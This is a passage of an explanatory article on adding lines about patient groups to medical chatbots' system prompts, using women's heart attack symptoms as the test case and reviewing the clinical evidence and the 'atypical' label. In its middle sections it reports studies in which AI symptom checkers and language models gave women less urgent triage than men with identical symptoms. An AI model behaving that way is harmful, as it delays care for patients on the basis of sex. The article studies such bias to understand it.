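# Naming Demographic Groups in Medical AI Prompts: Women's Heart Attack Symptoms as a Test Case

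## Background: heart attacks, language models and prompts about patient groups

Demographic counterbalancing is the practice of adding text about demographic groups to an artificial intelligence (AI) system's instructions to offset a bias that its developer expects. Heart attacks in women are an obvious place to try it. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of AI models that sort emergency patients by urgency, collects clinical evidence that women with heart emergencies wait longer for evaluation and get less thorough work-ups than men with equivalent presentations. A developer who knows this may want to add a line about women to a medical chatbot's instructions.

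In a constructed example, a 52-year-old woman tells a medical chatbot that she has nausea, breathlessness and upper back pain, but does not mention chest pain. The developer has placed a page of instructions above her message, where she cannot see it. One line reads: "Women often present with atypical heart attack symptoms." The chatbot's reply may determine whether she calls an ambulance or takes an antacid and goes to bed.

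### Heart attacks and the tests for them

A heart attack, or myocardial infarction (MI), is the death of heart muscle from lack of blood supply. Usually, a fatty plaque in the wall of a coronary artery, which supplies the heart with blood, ruptures or erodes, and a clot forms on it and blocks blood flow. Unstable angina often starts the same way but does not kill heart muscle. The patient has new symptoms at rest or on slight exertion, or old symptoms that suddenly get worse, and blood tests show no new muscle damage. Doctors group MI and unstable angina as acute coronary syndrome (ACS).

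Doctors rely mainly on two tests at first. One, the electrocardiogram (ECG), records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A raised stretch of the trace, called ST-segment elevation, generally means that an artery has closed and needs reopening at once. Mills, Newby and colleagues set out the current diagnostic criteria in *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, on behalf of four European, American and international heart organisations. They warn that the ECG is often normal or inconclusive in people who turn out to have an MI.

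The other test measures troponin, a protein that heart muscle cells release into the blood when they are damaged. The level starts to climb two to three hours after symptoms begin and peaks at 12 to 24 hours. To diagnose MI, doctors look for a level that rises or falls between samples, with at least one value above the limit that 99% of healthy people of the same sex stay under. This limit is lower for women than for men. Doctors also need evidence that a shortage of blood caused the damage, which can come from symptoms, the ECG or imaging. A single sample taken on arrival and compared with that limit detects around 90% of MIs overall, but as few as 70% among patients who arrive within three hours of the first symptom, so hospitals usually repeat the test.

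Somebody has to decide to do either test, and that decision rests mostly on symptoms. Hospitals could measure troponin in everyone who feels sick, but the results would be hard to interpret because sepsis, kidney disease and stroke commonly raise the level too. In an emergency department, a nurse or doctor picks out the patients in whom a raised level would be informative, but the woman in the example is relying on the chatbot for now.

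Her symptoms fit an MI, but they also fit many other conditions, most of them less dangerous. Mills and colleagues list nausea, breathlessness and back pain among the symptoms of an MI. They note that chest pain is the most common symptom in both women and men, but that some patients have none. Patients without chest pain are more often diagnosed late and more likely to die in hospital. The developer wants to prevent these late diagnoses. The developer's wording is less apt, because Mills and colleagues advise against calling symptoms "typical" or "atypical".

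### Language models and system prompts

The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It learns to do this through training, and the systematic review *Generative Language Models for Disease Treatment Recommendations* describes the usual two stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model vast amounts of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts that text well. In fine-tuning, they adjust the weights again using a smaller set of examples for a particular job, such as medical questions with approved answers.

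A finished model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The text it receives differs from one conversation to the next, and part of that text is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer writes in ordinary language. Microsoft's *System prompt engineering*, a guide for designers, describes the system prompt as "behind the scenes" but says it "shapes every response people receive". Anthropic's *System prompts* gives a sense of the usual contents. Anthropic starts every conversation in its own Claude apps with a system prompt that provides up-to-date information and encourages the model to discuss topics factually, and it revises this prompt from time to time. Those revisions do not apply to products that other firms build on Claude through its programming interface, so a hospital that builds a chatbot that way writes its own system prompt.

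The model answers users' messages under these instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, about the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes a chain of command that covers instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The woman in the example cannot control the line about women and has no way of knowing it is there.

Such a line can alter the reply because the model predicts each word from all the words before it. If "women", "atypical" and "heart attack" appear at the top of the conversation, continuations that involve those ideas become more likely. Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, put 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions to each of 47 models, first plain and then followed by a one-sentence request to consider equity. With no change to the models' weights,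 the share of answers that brought in a patient's race, income, sex or similar detail that the question had not mentioned rose from 0.7% to 33.1%, and it rose in every model. An irrelevant sentence in the same position left the rate at 0.7%. Most of the additions were general remarks that did not change the answer.

The sentence in the example probably gives the model no new information, because textbooks and patient leaflets have repeated the claim about women for years and it will have appeared many times in the model's pre-training data. But putting it in the system prompt makes the claim prominent in every conversation, including conversations with men.

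A developer could pursue the same goal by fine-tuning the model, which would mean collecting cases of women whose MIs came without chest pain, pairing them with good answers and updating the weights on them. The change would persist whatever the system prompt contained. But fine-tuning takes data, money and access to the weights, which a clinic renting a model may not have. According to *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, a 2025 comparison, prompting was the common way to adapt models and few medical applications had used fine-tuning. A prompt takes a minute to edit, but the viewpoint article *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* warns that changes to a system prompt can lead to different recommendations for managing the same patient.

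### Four ways to handle patient groups at the prompt

Developers worried about bias have several options that don't change the model's weights, and each relies on its own assumptions about medicine and the model.

An *ignore instruction* tells the model to leave sex, race and similar attributes out of its judgement. Young and Matthews tested one that included the sentence "Do NOT let patient demographics (age, gender, race, name) influence your clinical judgment." A developer who uses this instruction assumes that patients with the same complaint and vital signs should get the same answer, so that any difference between a woman and a man is bias. This wording also excludes age, though any triage nurse would want to use the fact that a woman is 52 and not 22. The developer also trusts the model to predict as if the word "woman" were absent, although it is still in the text.

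An *attend instruction* instead asks the model to take disparities between groups into account. One of Mardian and Liu's read, in part, "account for disparities affecting racial and ethnic minorities, LGBTQ+ patients". A version for the running example might be: "Take into account disparities in the diagnosis of heart disease in women." The developer here assumes that the disparities are real, that the model has accurate information about them and that it can work out what to do about them. The last of these is hard because disparities can call for opposite responses, and the instruction leaves open which one to act on. Doctors are slower to spot ACS in women, which is a reason for more urgency. Women in their early fifties also have fewer MIs than men of that age, which, taken alone, is a reason for less.

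A *claim instruction* states a supposed fact about a group, such as "Women often present with atypical heart attack symptoms." For it to help, the fact has to be true, the wording has to convey it and the model has to draw the right conclusion. This example doesn't specify how often or which symptoms. A model could take it to mean that nausea and back pain in a woman may well be a heart attack, or that her symptoms are a poor match for one, because "atypical" can suggest a poor match. The claim is also a contested group difference, one whose size, cause, wording or clinical use experts dispute, but the instruction doesn't mention the dispute.

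*Blinding* removes the demographic details before the model receives the case, so the model needs no instruction to ignore them. "52-year-old woman with nausea, breathlessness and upper back pain" becomes "Patient with nausea, breathlessness and upper back pain." Young and Matthews deleted the whole line that held the patient's name, age and sex and changed the remaining pronouns to "they". Like the ignore instruction, blinding assumes that the answer does not depend on the patient's sex. This is false when the model has to interpret a troponin result, because the limit differs for women and men. Blinding also assumes that the rest of the text does not reveal the patient's sex, but people often reveal it to chatbots by mentioning their menopause or their prostate.

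### Counterfactual pairs, flip rates and the noise floor

To find out whether sex changes a model's answer, testers write the same case twice and alter only the demographic detail. The two versions form a *counterfactual pair*. In one of Young and Matthews's pairs, Keisha is a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain and rapid breathing, and DeShawn is a 59-year-old man with the same complaint and the same vital signs to the last digit. (That pair changes the name along with the sex, and a name can sway a model by itself. A stricter pair for the running example would change "woman" to "man" and nothing else.)

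The *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the answer changes. If a model assigns a different urgency to the two versions in 30 of 200 pairs, the flip rate is 15%.

Some of those flips may have nothing to do with sex, because language models can answer the same prompt differently each time. So the tester also runs 200 prompts a second time, unchanged, and finds that 8 answers differ. That share, 4%, is the *noise floor*. Roughly 11 of the 15 percentage points are left that could be due to sex. Young and Matthews measured a noise floor for one of their models, Gemini-3-Flash, with its randomness setting at zero. Of the 499 cases they ran twice, 2 (0.4%) came out differently. That noise floor is low, but it applies to one model on one service, and another model's answers could vary much more.

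The flip rate doesn't show which sex gets the less urgent answer more often. The woman might have gotten it in 20 of the 30 flips and the man in 10, in which case the model leans against women. If each got it 15 times, the model is erratic about sex but doesn't favor either one. The rate also doesn't measure whether the answers are any good, since a chatbot that told everybody to take an antacid would have a flip rate of zero.

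### Does the added sentence correct an error or introduce one?

The effect of the developer's line about women depends first on what the chatbot would have written without it. If the model would have put the woman's symptoms down to a stomach upset, and the line makes it send her for an ECG and a troponin test, the line has corrected a case of undertriage, which means assigning a patient less urgency than the reference judgement gives. If the model would have sent her anyway, the line has no error to correct and can at best do no harm. The man who types the same three symptoms the next morning gets the same system prompt, and a line that links those symptoms to women might make the model treat his as less urgent.

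Something close to the constructed case has happened with a real product. Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026), in *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, entered fatigue, jaw ache, upper back pain, nausea and breathlessness, with no chest pain, into Docus AI, a symptom checker for the public, once for a man in his forties and once for a woman of the same age. The man's report rated the probability of ACS as high. The woman's rated it as moderate, next to a statement close to the developer's sentence, that ACS can present "atypically, especially in women". Chance could account for the gap, because the test was run only once for each patient, always with the man first, and there was no measure of how much the ratings vary between identical runs. Isabel Healthcare, another of the three products in the audit, ranked heart attack first for the woman and third for the man on the same symptoms.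 The Docus result does show that a model can include the supposedly corrective fact in its report and still give the woman a lower estimate.

Khan and Paasche-Orlow give a reason why a fact about women might not help a particular woman. The claim about atypical symptoms describes how often women with ACS have such symptoms. A woman asking about her own symptoms needs to know how likely she is to have ACS given those symptoms, which can't be worked out from the first figure alone.

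A true fact about a group can even push a model toward a dangerous answer. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models a case of two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. Wong changed only the patient's age and sex and ran each version 30 times. At age 25, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the man to the emergency room in 96.7% of runs and the woman in 6.7%. The other two models also sent the man more often, by 60 and 23 percentage points. For the young woman, the models tended to diagnose idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that is several times more common in women of childbearing age and that doctors often manage outside hospital. For the man, they still considered a brain tumour. Wong argues that the symptoms call for urgent investigation under either diagnosis,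 since the pressure can cause permanent loss of sight. No clinicians judged the cases, so the study is stronger evidence of a gap between the sexes than of which patient got the right answer.

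## How heart attack symptoms differ between women and men

The developer's line about women is a claim about how often symptoms occur. Researchers have been counting the symptoms of women and men with heart attacks for decades, and in 2020 van Oosterhout and colleagues pooled 27 of these studies in a meta-analysis. According to Healio's *ACS presentation may differ in women vs. men* (2020), the studies covered 1,226,163 patients with confirmed acute coronary syndrome (ACS). The average age in each study ranged from 47 to 69 for men and from 47 to 78 for women.

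| Symptom | Women | Men | Odds ratio, women against men (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 74% | 79% | 0.70 (0.63–0.78) |
| Breathlessness | 48% | 40% | 1.34 (1.21–1.48) |
| Sweating | 44% | 47% | 0.84 (0.76–0.94) |
| Nausea or vomiting | 39% | 28% | 1.64 (1.48–1.82) |

Chest pain was by far the most common symptom in both sexes. The next two were breathlessness and sweating, in that order for women and the reverse for men. Pain in the left arm and shoulder was about equally common (38% of women, 37% of men). The largest relative difference was in pain between the shoulder blades, which was more common in women, with an odds ratio of 2.15 (1.95–2.37). Van Oosterhout and colleagues also found that these patterns had barely changed since the early 2000s.

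### What an odds ratio of 0.70 means

The odds of a symptom are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't. Out of 100 men with ACS, 79 have chest pain and 21 do not, so their odds are 79 / 21 = 3.76. An odds ratio is the women's odds divided by the men's. If the ratio is 0.70, the women's odds are 3.76 × 0.70 = 2.63. The share of people with a symptom equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so about 72% of women (2.63 / 3.63) would have chest pain, compared with 79% of men.

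The table lists 74% for women, not 72%. Small mismatches like this are normal because a pooled odds ratio averages the comparisons within each study, while the pooled percentages average each sex's figures separately.

It is easy to read 0.70 as "women are 30% less likely to have chest pain". That would put women at 55%, which is badly wrong. The mistake happens in the other direction too. The European Society of Cardiology's *Women’s heart attack symptoms are not all that different* (2020), a press release about the same meta-analysis, describes women as 64% more likely to have nausea or vomiting. The odds are 64% higher, but the share of patients rises from 28% to 39%, which is about 39% more. (The release also gives women 26% lower odds of sweating, which does not match the odds ratio of 0.84.)

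Odds ratios also make differences look larger when a symptom is very common. Gopal, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Sex disparities in STEMI pathophysiology*, cite a more recent meta-analysis of heart attacks with ST-segment elevation (STEMI), in which 88.3% of women and 92.4% of men had chest pain, figures they attribute to younger patients. These percentages give an odds ratio of 0.62, which looks like a bigger difference than 0.70, although the gap is four percentage points instead of five.

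I² estimates how much of the variation between studies goes beyond what chance would produce. In van Oosterhout's results, it was 0% for pain between the shoulder blades and 84.5% for chest pain. The 0.70 for chest pain is therefore an average over studies that disagree. Some of them found a much larger gap, and others found none.

### The US registry

Canto, Rogers and colleagues, in *Association of age and sex with myocardial infarction symptom presentation*, found one of the larger gaps between women and men. They used the National Registry of Myocardial Infarction, an industry-funded record of US hospital admissions from 1994 to 2006. Among 1,143,513 heart attack patients, 42.0% of the women and 30.7% of the men arrived without chest pain.

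The definition of chest pain covered any discomfort, pressure or tightness in the chest, as well as pain in the arm, neck or jaw, according to I.M. Matters' *Different MI presentations between the sexes diminish with age* (2012). Even under this broad definition, 42% of women had no chest pain on record.

According to the American College of Cardiology's *Association of Age and Sex With Myocardial Infarction Symptom Presentation* (2012), Canto and colleagues began with 2,160,671 registry patients at 1,977 hospitals. They excluded almost half before the analysis because the patients had transferred from another hospital, had heart attack as a secondary diagnosis, or were missing information on age, sex or symptoms. Nobody knows whether the patients with missing symptoms resembled the rest.

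Age accounts for much of the 11-point gap. The women in the registry averaged 73.9 years old and the men 66.5, and heart attacks without chest pain become more common with age in both sexes. *Sex Differences in Acute Coronary Syndrome Symptom Presentation in Young Patients* (Khan, Daskalopoulou and colleagues, 2013) gives the registry's figures by age. Among patients under 55, 20.6% of women and 14.8% of men had no chest pain. Among those 65 or older, the figures were 47% and 41%. The gap is about six points in both age groups, roughly half the overall gap.

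Canto and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for other differences between the patients, the effect of sex was larger in younger patients and nearly disappeared in the oldest. The odds ratio for having no chest pain, women against men, was 1.30 under age 45, 1.26 from 45 to 54, 1.24 from 55 to 64, 1.13 from 65 to 74 and 1.03 from 75 on. Even the largest effect is modest in percentages. If 14.8% of men have no chest pain, as was the case for men under 55, an odds ratio of 1.30 means that about 18% of women have none.

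The registry is so large that its confidence intervals are only a fraction of a percentage point wide. That rules out chance as an explanation for the gap, but hospitals could have made the same kind of error in recording symptoms across all million records.

### Studies that interviewed the patients

Ferry, Anand and colleagues (2019), in *Presenting Symptoms in Men and Women Diagnosed With Myocardial Infarction*, tried to avoid that flaw. Their study was part of High-STEACS, a trial of a more sensitive troponin test, and took place in the emergency department of the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh. Any adult whose doctor had ordered a troponin test for suspected ACS could take part. A research nurse who did not know the test result asked each patient about their symptoms and recorded the answers. Two doctors later decided independently whether the patient had had an MI.

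Of the 1,941 patients Ferry and colleagues studied, 92% of the women and 91% of the men had chest pain. Among those with a type 1 MI, the kind caused by a ruptured plaque and a clot, the figure was 93% for both sexes (84 of 90 women and 171 of 184 men). Typical pain was more common in women with MI than in men with MI, at 77% against 59%. Ferry and colleagues counted pain as typical if it was in the chest, arm or jaw and the patient described it with words such as heavy, tight, squeezing or crushing.

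This contradicts the developer's line fairly directly, but the study had only 90 women with MI. With so few, the true difference in chest pain between women and men could plausibly be as much as six points in either direction. The result is therefore compatible with the five-point gap in van Oosterhout's meta-analysis, but much harder to reconcile with the registry's 11 points.

In the 2018 VIRGO study, Lichtman and colleagues interviewed 2,009 women and 976 men aged 18 to 55 during their stays at 103 US hospitals for heart attacks. They deliberately recruited more women, who make up a minority of heart attack patients at that age. Chest pain was the main symptom in both sexes, and women reported a wider range of other symptoms whether or not they had chest pain (Relias Media, *AMI in Young Women Usually Presents With Chest Pain, Other Symptoms*, 2018).

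Medical Dialogues' *Young women and men with acute MI present with different symptomatology* also reports how VIRGO patients interpreted their symptoms. Women were more likely than men to attribute them to stress or anxiety (21% against 12%), and men were more likely to attribute them to a muscle problem (21% against 15%). Before going into hospital, 30% of the women and 22% of the men had already sought medical help for similar symptoms. Of these patients, 53% of the women and 37% of the men said the clinician had not thought the problem was their heart. Patients gave these accounts after a heart attack and may remember a missed diagnosis more clearly than a correct one, though it isn't obvious that this would affect women more than men.

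Khan and colleagues studied a similar age group, 1,015 patients aged 55 or younger with ACS, mostly in Canada. They surveyed the patients in hospital about 37 symptoms and found that 19.0% of women and 13.7% of men had no chest pain. These figures are close to the registry's 20.6% and 14.8% for patients under 55, although the registry used hospital records rather than interviews. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems because Khan and colleagues counted mild chest pain as no chest pain, while the registry counted arm and jaw pain as chest pain. Women were still more likely than men to have no chest pain after Khan and colleagues adjusted for age, diabetes, anxiety, the type of ACS and other factors (odds ratio 1.95, with a wide confidence interval of 1.23 to 3.11).

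Khan and colleagues also searched statistically for symptoms that tend to occur together in patients without chest pain, but found no characteristic set in either sex. Women and men mostly reported the same symptoms: weakness, feeling hot, breathlessness, cold sweats and pain in the left arm or shoulder. Patients without chest pain had fewer symptoms in total than patients with it.

Rubini Gimenez, Reiter and colleagues, in *Sex-specific chest pain characteristics in the early diagnosis of acute myocardial infarction*, asked whether doctors could use different features of chest pain to diagnose an MI in women than in men. They enrolled 2,475 consecutive patients with acute chest pain at nine emergency departments and recorded 34 features of the pain. Women reported some of these features more often than men did, including, according to Healio's *Use of sex-specific chest pain symptoms unsupported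 in early MI diagnosis* (2013), pressure-like pain, sudden onset, a duration over 30 minutes, pain spreading to the throat or back, and breathlessness.

Rubini Gimenez and colleagues measured how much each feature helps with diagnosis using the likelihood ratio, the share of MI patients who have the feature divided by the share of other patients who have it. A feature with a ratio of 1 doesn't help distinguish MI patients from the others. The ratio was similar in women and men for 31 of the 34 features. The other three described how long the pain lasted and whether it was easing. Their ratios differed by sex but were close to 1 in both sexes, so they didn't help much with diagnosis.

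In Ferry's study, 81% of women with a type 1 MI described their pain with one of the textbook words, but so did 69% of women without one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.18. A ratio this close to 1 changes the probability of an MI very little. About 12% of all the women in the study had a type 1 MI, compared with about 14% of those who used the textbook words. Ferry and colleagues conclude that typical symptoms predict MI better in women than in men. Their data lean that way, but the confidence intervals for the two sexes overlap a good deal, and the likelihood ratios for having at least three typical features were 1.18 in women and 1.09 in men.

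In the 2026 Universal Definition, Mills and colleagues state that the sensitivity of chest pain for MI, meaning the share of people with an MI who have chest pain, is high and similar in women and men. They also report in the same section that women with ACS have lower odds of chest pain than men. The two statements are compatible if a gap of around five points counts as similar. Nicholas Mills is the last author of the Edinburgh study, and Rubini Gimenez is also on the task force that wrote the definition, so the definition is not wholly independent of their research.

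### Why the studies disagree

A 2007 review of 69 studies by Canto and colleagues found that 30% to 37% of women and 17% to 27% of men had no chest discomfort, depending on the size and type of study, according to Health Imaging's *AIM*. The reviewers decided against a formal meta-analysis because the studies differed too much in size and in how they reported symptoms, according to NEJM Clinician. The reported range has since widened.

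| Source | Patients | How researchers learned of symptoms | Women with chest pain | Men with chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Identification of Gender Differences in Acute Myocardial Infarction Presentation and Management* | MI, one hospital in Pakistan | Discharge summaries | 56% | 69% |
| Canto and colleagues | MI, US registry | Hospital records | 58% | 69% |
| Van Oosterhout and colleagues | ACS, 27 studies | Mixed | 74% | 79% |
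| Khan and colleagues | ACS, aged 55 or younger | Survey in hospital | 81% | 86% |
| Meta-analysis that Gopal and colleagues cite | STEMI, younger patients | Mixed | 88% | 92% |
| Ferry and colleagues | Type 1 MI without ST-segment elevation | Interview before diagnosis | 93% | 93% |

The two studies that reported the least chest pain both relied on hospital staff's notes. A doctor who hears "it's more of a pressure, not really a pain" may write "no chest pain", and anyone who reads the notes later will count the patient as having none. Ferry and colleagues think this explains much of the disagreement. They cite research suggesting that women and men have the same sensations but describe them differently, and an observational study in which clinicians reshaped patients' accounts to fit a diagnosis. Notes can also omit symptoms. In the Pakistani study, researchers used software to search 5,358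 discharge summaries and found no symptoms in 2,019, in some cases because the patient had arrived critically ill or from another hospital.

Interviews leave out patients who are too ill to give consent or answer questions. The registry includes these patients, and some of them may have had no chest pain, or no chance to mention it. Ferry's nurses interviewed patients before anyone had told them what was wrong, while VIRGO's patients already knew they had had a heart attack, and that could affect which symptoms they thought worth mentioning.

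The registry's patients were old and Khan's were young, and that age difference alone would produce very different rates of chest pain. Symptoms also vary with age among women. In *What's the Risk?*, a study of women with suspected ACS, 80.6% of those under 65 reported chest discomfort, compared with 57.7% of those 65 or older. The older women also reported less nausea, sweating and breathlessness. If a study compares women in their seventies with men in their sixties without adjusting for age, some of the effect of age will look like an effect of sex.

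The difference in chest pain between women and men depends partly on which heart attacks (MIs) a study counts. Ferry and colleagues separated type 1 MI from type 2, in which another illness, such as anaemia or a racing heartbeat, starves the heart of oxygen. (Mills and colleagues now call type 2 "secondary MI".) Chest pain is less common in type 2, which made up 30% of the women's MIs and 17% of the men's in the Edinburgh study. Among patients with type 2, 82% of women and 87% of men had chest pain. When both types are counted together, the figures are 90% for women and 92% for men. Type 1 alone showed no gap, so the small gap in the combined figures is partly due to type 2 making up more of the women's MIs.

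Ferry and colleagues left out patients with ST-segment elevation, who usually go straight to treatment, so their 93% does not cover the most urgent heart attacks. An older troponin test with a single threshold for both sexes would have missed 27 of the 90 women with a type 1 MI. Older studies would have missed such women, but these 27 had much the same symptoms as the other women, so their absence probably doesn't explain the difference.

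Studies of confirmed heart attacks include only patients who were tested. If a woman with nausea and back pain is sent home with antacids without being tested, she is not in the registry, the meta-analysis or Ferry's sample. Ferry and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may not have tested patients with less typical symptoms, but argue that hospitals test so freely that the effect should be small. VIRGO's figures on earlier visits give some reason to doubt this argument, at least outside the emergency department.

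Some studies included only people with chest pain, so they cannot show how many women have heart attacks without it. Rubini Gimenez and colleagues restricted their study this way, which suited their question. *Sex differences in chest pain presentation, triage assessment, and outcomes* did the same, following 1,802 people who contacted urgent primary care with chest pain. Most features of the pain were the same in both sexes, although women more often reported pain behind the breastbone and pain that spread.

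The problem also affects the pooled figures. Cardeillac, Lefebvre and colleagues (2022), in *Symptoms of Infarction in Women*, combined 15 studies and found chest pain in 78% of women and 85% of men, a risk ratio (one percentage divided by the other) of 0.91. One of the studies was a registry in Kerala, India, that admitted only patients with chest pain. Another was the US registry, which supplied 1,143,513 of the 1,213,709 patients. Cardeillac and colleagues describe all 15 studies as prospective, with researchers collecting symptoms in a standard way as patients came in, but Ferry and colleagues describe the US registry as retrospective data from clinical records. The meta-analysis is useful for its breadth, but it does not separately confirm the results above because it includes the US registry and the studies by Ferry, Lichtman and Rubini Gimenez.

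If doctors miss painless heart attacks in both sexes, all these studies overstate how common chest pain is. If they miss them more often in women, the studies also understate the gap between women and men. According to Mills and colleagues, when researchers scan the hearts of people over 70 in the general population, about one in five shows signs of an undiagnosed heart attack, though most of these are small. Some of those people had symptoms that they or their doctor dismissed, and there is no good way to find out years later whether their chest hurt.

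### Three claims to keep apart

"Women have different heart attack symptoms" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them is not equally good.

*Most women with a heart attack have chest pain.* This is one of the most secure findings in the field. It holds in every row of the table above, including the studies that relied on incomplete records and the registry in which women's average age was almost 74. It may not hold for undiagnosed heart attacks, for which there are no comparable figures.

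Somewhat more women than men probably have heart attacks without chest pain, and the difference is probably around five percentage points among diagnosed patients of all ages together. Van Oosterhout's meta-analysis, the registry and Khan's study of younger patients all support this. Ferry and colleagues found no difference, and *Symptoms suggestive of acute coronary syndrome* (2017) describes similar rates of chest pain in women and men evaluated for ACS, so a careful interview may shrink the difference or remove it in some groups. Nobody has shown how much of the remaining difference comes from biology and how much from language, note-taking or the mix of heart attack types.

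Sex also matters less than age in whether a heart attack causes chest pain. In the registry, the share of patients without chest pain was about 15% among men under 55 and 41% among men 65 or older. Within each age group, it was about six points higher among women than among men. A developer who wanted to warn a chatbot about heart attacks without chest pain would have a better reason to mention old age or diabetes than sex. Mills and colleagues also link diabetes to these heart attacks.

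*Women report more accompanying symptoms.* This is the most consistent finding about sex differences across the studies, and it holds however researchers collected the data. In Khan's study, women with chest pain had 5.8 symptoms on average and men 4.7. In the 2017 study, women with ACS had 6.1 and men 5.5. Cardeillac and colleagues found that nausea or vomiting was 40% more common in women and palpitations 67% more common. Even in Edinburgh, where chest pain was equally common, 34% of all the women tested had nausea, compared with 22% of the men, and 31% had pain spreading to the back, compared with 17%. Sweating, however, was slightly less common in women in the study by van Oosterhout and colleagues.

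In most women, these symptoms accompany chest pain rather than replace it. Ferry and colleagues suggest that the idea of an atypical female heart attack took hold because women describe nausea, palpitations and an aching back along with chest pain, and the extra symptoms make the heart attack harder to recognize.

The extra symptoms are also common in women who are not having a heart attack. In Edinburgh, 62% of women with a type 1 MI had at least one accompanying symptom such as nausea, sweating or breathlessness, compared with 60% of women without a type 1 MI. These symptoms therefore barely helped doctors in that emergency department tell whether a woman was having a heart attack, even though women reported them more often than men. The woman using the chatbot has such symptoms without chest pain. Only six of the 90 Edinburgh women with a type 1 MI had no chest pain, which is far too few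 to estimate her risk.

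## The dispute over calling women's symptoms atypical

The word "atypical" in the developer's line comes from a method of sorting chest pain that cardiologists in Los Angeles published around 1980. They designed it for stable chest pain, the kind that comes and goes over months, and used it for both men and women.

### Typical angina as a step in a calculation

Angina is discomfort from heart muscle that gets too little blood. Stable angina usually comes on with effort, when the heart needs more blood than a narrowed artery can deliver, and fades with rest. In *Analysis of probability as an aid in the clinical diagnosis* (1979), George Diamond and James Forrester reviewed the literature to estimate how likely a patient was, before any tests, to have such a narrowing, given their age, sex and symptoms. In *Application of Conditional Probability Analysis to the Clinical Diagnosis*, published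 a year later, they and their colleagues tried the method on 43 patients.

A cardiologist checked whether each patient's pain was behind the breastbone, was brought on by exertion, and was relieved within ten minutes by rest or nitroglycerin (a drug that widens blood vessels). Pain with all three features was called typical angina, pain with two atypical angina, and pain with one nonanginal. The probabilities below come from the earlier review, which covered 28,948 patients. "Disease" means that at least one major coronary artery was narrowed by more than half.

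| Type of pain | Features present | Probability of disease, women aged 50–59 | Probability of disease, men aged 50–59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical angina | 3 | 79% | 92% |
| Atypical angina | 2 | 32% | 59% |
| Nonanginal pain | 1 | 8% | 22% |
| No discomfort | 0 | 3% | 10% |

A woman in her fifties with atypical angina had about a one-in-three chance of significant disease, and a man with the same pain was more likely than not to have it, so cardiologists would be concerned about both patients.

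The numbers were starting points for Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose the woman takes an exercise test and the ST segment of her ECG dips by 1.0 to 1.4 millimetres. Diamond and colleagues estimated that 23.3% of people with disease and 11.0% of people without it get this result, a likelihood ratio of 2.1. The result raises her odds of disease from 0.48 (0.324 / 0.676) to 1.02, a probability of about 50%. The same result raises the man's probability from 59% to 75%.

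The scheme had weaknesses from the start. Of the 43 patients, 81% were men, and 12 of the 31 who had disease reported nonanginal pain or none. The scheme also fits heart attacks poorly, because their pain often starts at rest and doesn't stop when the patient sits down. In the letter *Typical angina, atypical angina, and atypical chest pain*, the Spanish cardiologists Sagristà-Sauleda and Barrabés (2021) point out that crushing chest pain that comes only at rest doesn't qualify even as atypical angina. Yet if the attacks are brief and come at night, such pain strongly suggests a spasm of a coronary artery. The scheme also leaves out nausea and breathlessness, so two of the three complaints of the woman using the chatbot would not count.

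### How the word came to describe women

Doctors never settled on one definition of "atypical". Hickam, Sox and colleagues (1982), in *A study of the implicit criteria used in diagnosing chest pain*, noted that earlier studies had not described their criteria for typical and atypical angina well. They asked five internists to rate the histories of 190 patients as high or low risk, then inferred the internists' criteria from the ratings.

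Writers on heart attacks dropped exertion and relief from the definition of "typical" symptoms and added other symptoms. According to *Typical and Atypical Symptoms of Acute Coronary Syndrome*, "typical" usually has much the same meaning as in the Edinburgh study, while "atypical" often means pain in the back or upper belly, or pain that burns, stabs or resembles indigestion. But the UCSF Hospital Handbook, a teaching guide, lists burning and breathlessness as typical symptoms. *Myocardial Infarction Signs and Symptoms*, a systematic review (Schulte and Mayrovitz, 2023), classes both breathlessness and sweating as atypical, although sweating is slightly more common in men. *Gender Particularities and Prevalence of Atypical Clinical Presentation* set no definition in advance and relied on what the treating doctors had written in the discharge papers.

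With definitions this loose, the counts can hardly be compared. Kwok, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and outcomes of patients with acute coronary syndrome*, pooled 43 studies with 1,691,401 patients and found that the share with an atypical presentation ranged from 4.6% in one study to 74.2% in another. The pooled share was 11.6% for an atypical presentation and 33.6% for no chest pain at all. These two figures come from different groups of studies, so the second can be larger than the first even if having no chest pain is the clearest case of an atypical presentation.

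In *Sex Differences in the Pathophysiology, Treatment, and Outcomes in IHD*, a review of ischaemic heart disease, Sanghavi and Gulati (2015) trace the typical/atypical distinction to Diamond and Forrester. They explain that doctors more recently began to call women's symptoms "atypical angina" because some women have breathlessness, fatigue and weakness, or describe their pain in different words. They also write that typical angina is still the most common presentation in women with acute coronary syndrome.

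The difference between the sexes can disappear under the strict three-feature definition. NEJM Clinician's *Typical angina vs atypical chest pain* summarises a study of 2,525 people evaluated for ACS in the chest pain unit of one New York hospital. The researchers used almost exactly Diamond and Forrester's criteria and found that symptoms did not vary significantly by sex, though such a unit sees few patients without chest pain.

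### The case for warning about women's symptoms

The developer has a serious argument for the line, even if the word "atypical" is dropped. Some people have no chest pain during a heart attack, and this is more common in women. Patients and doctors miss these heart attacks more often, so treatment comes later and more patients die. Telling people about the other symptoms should save lives.

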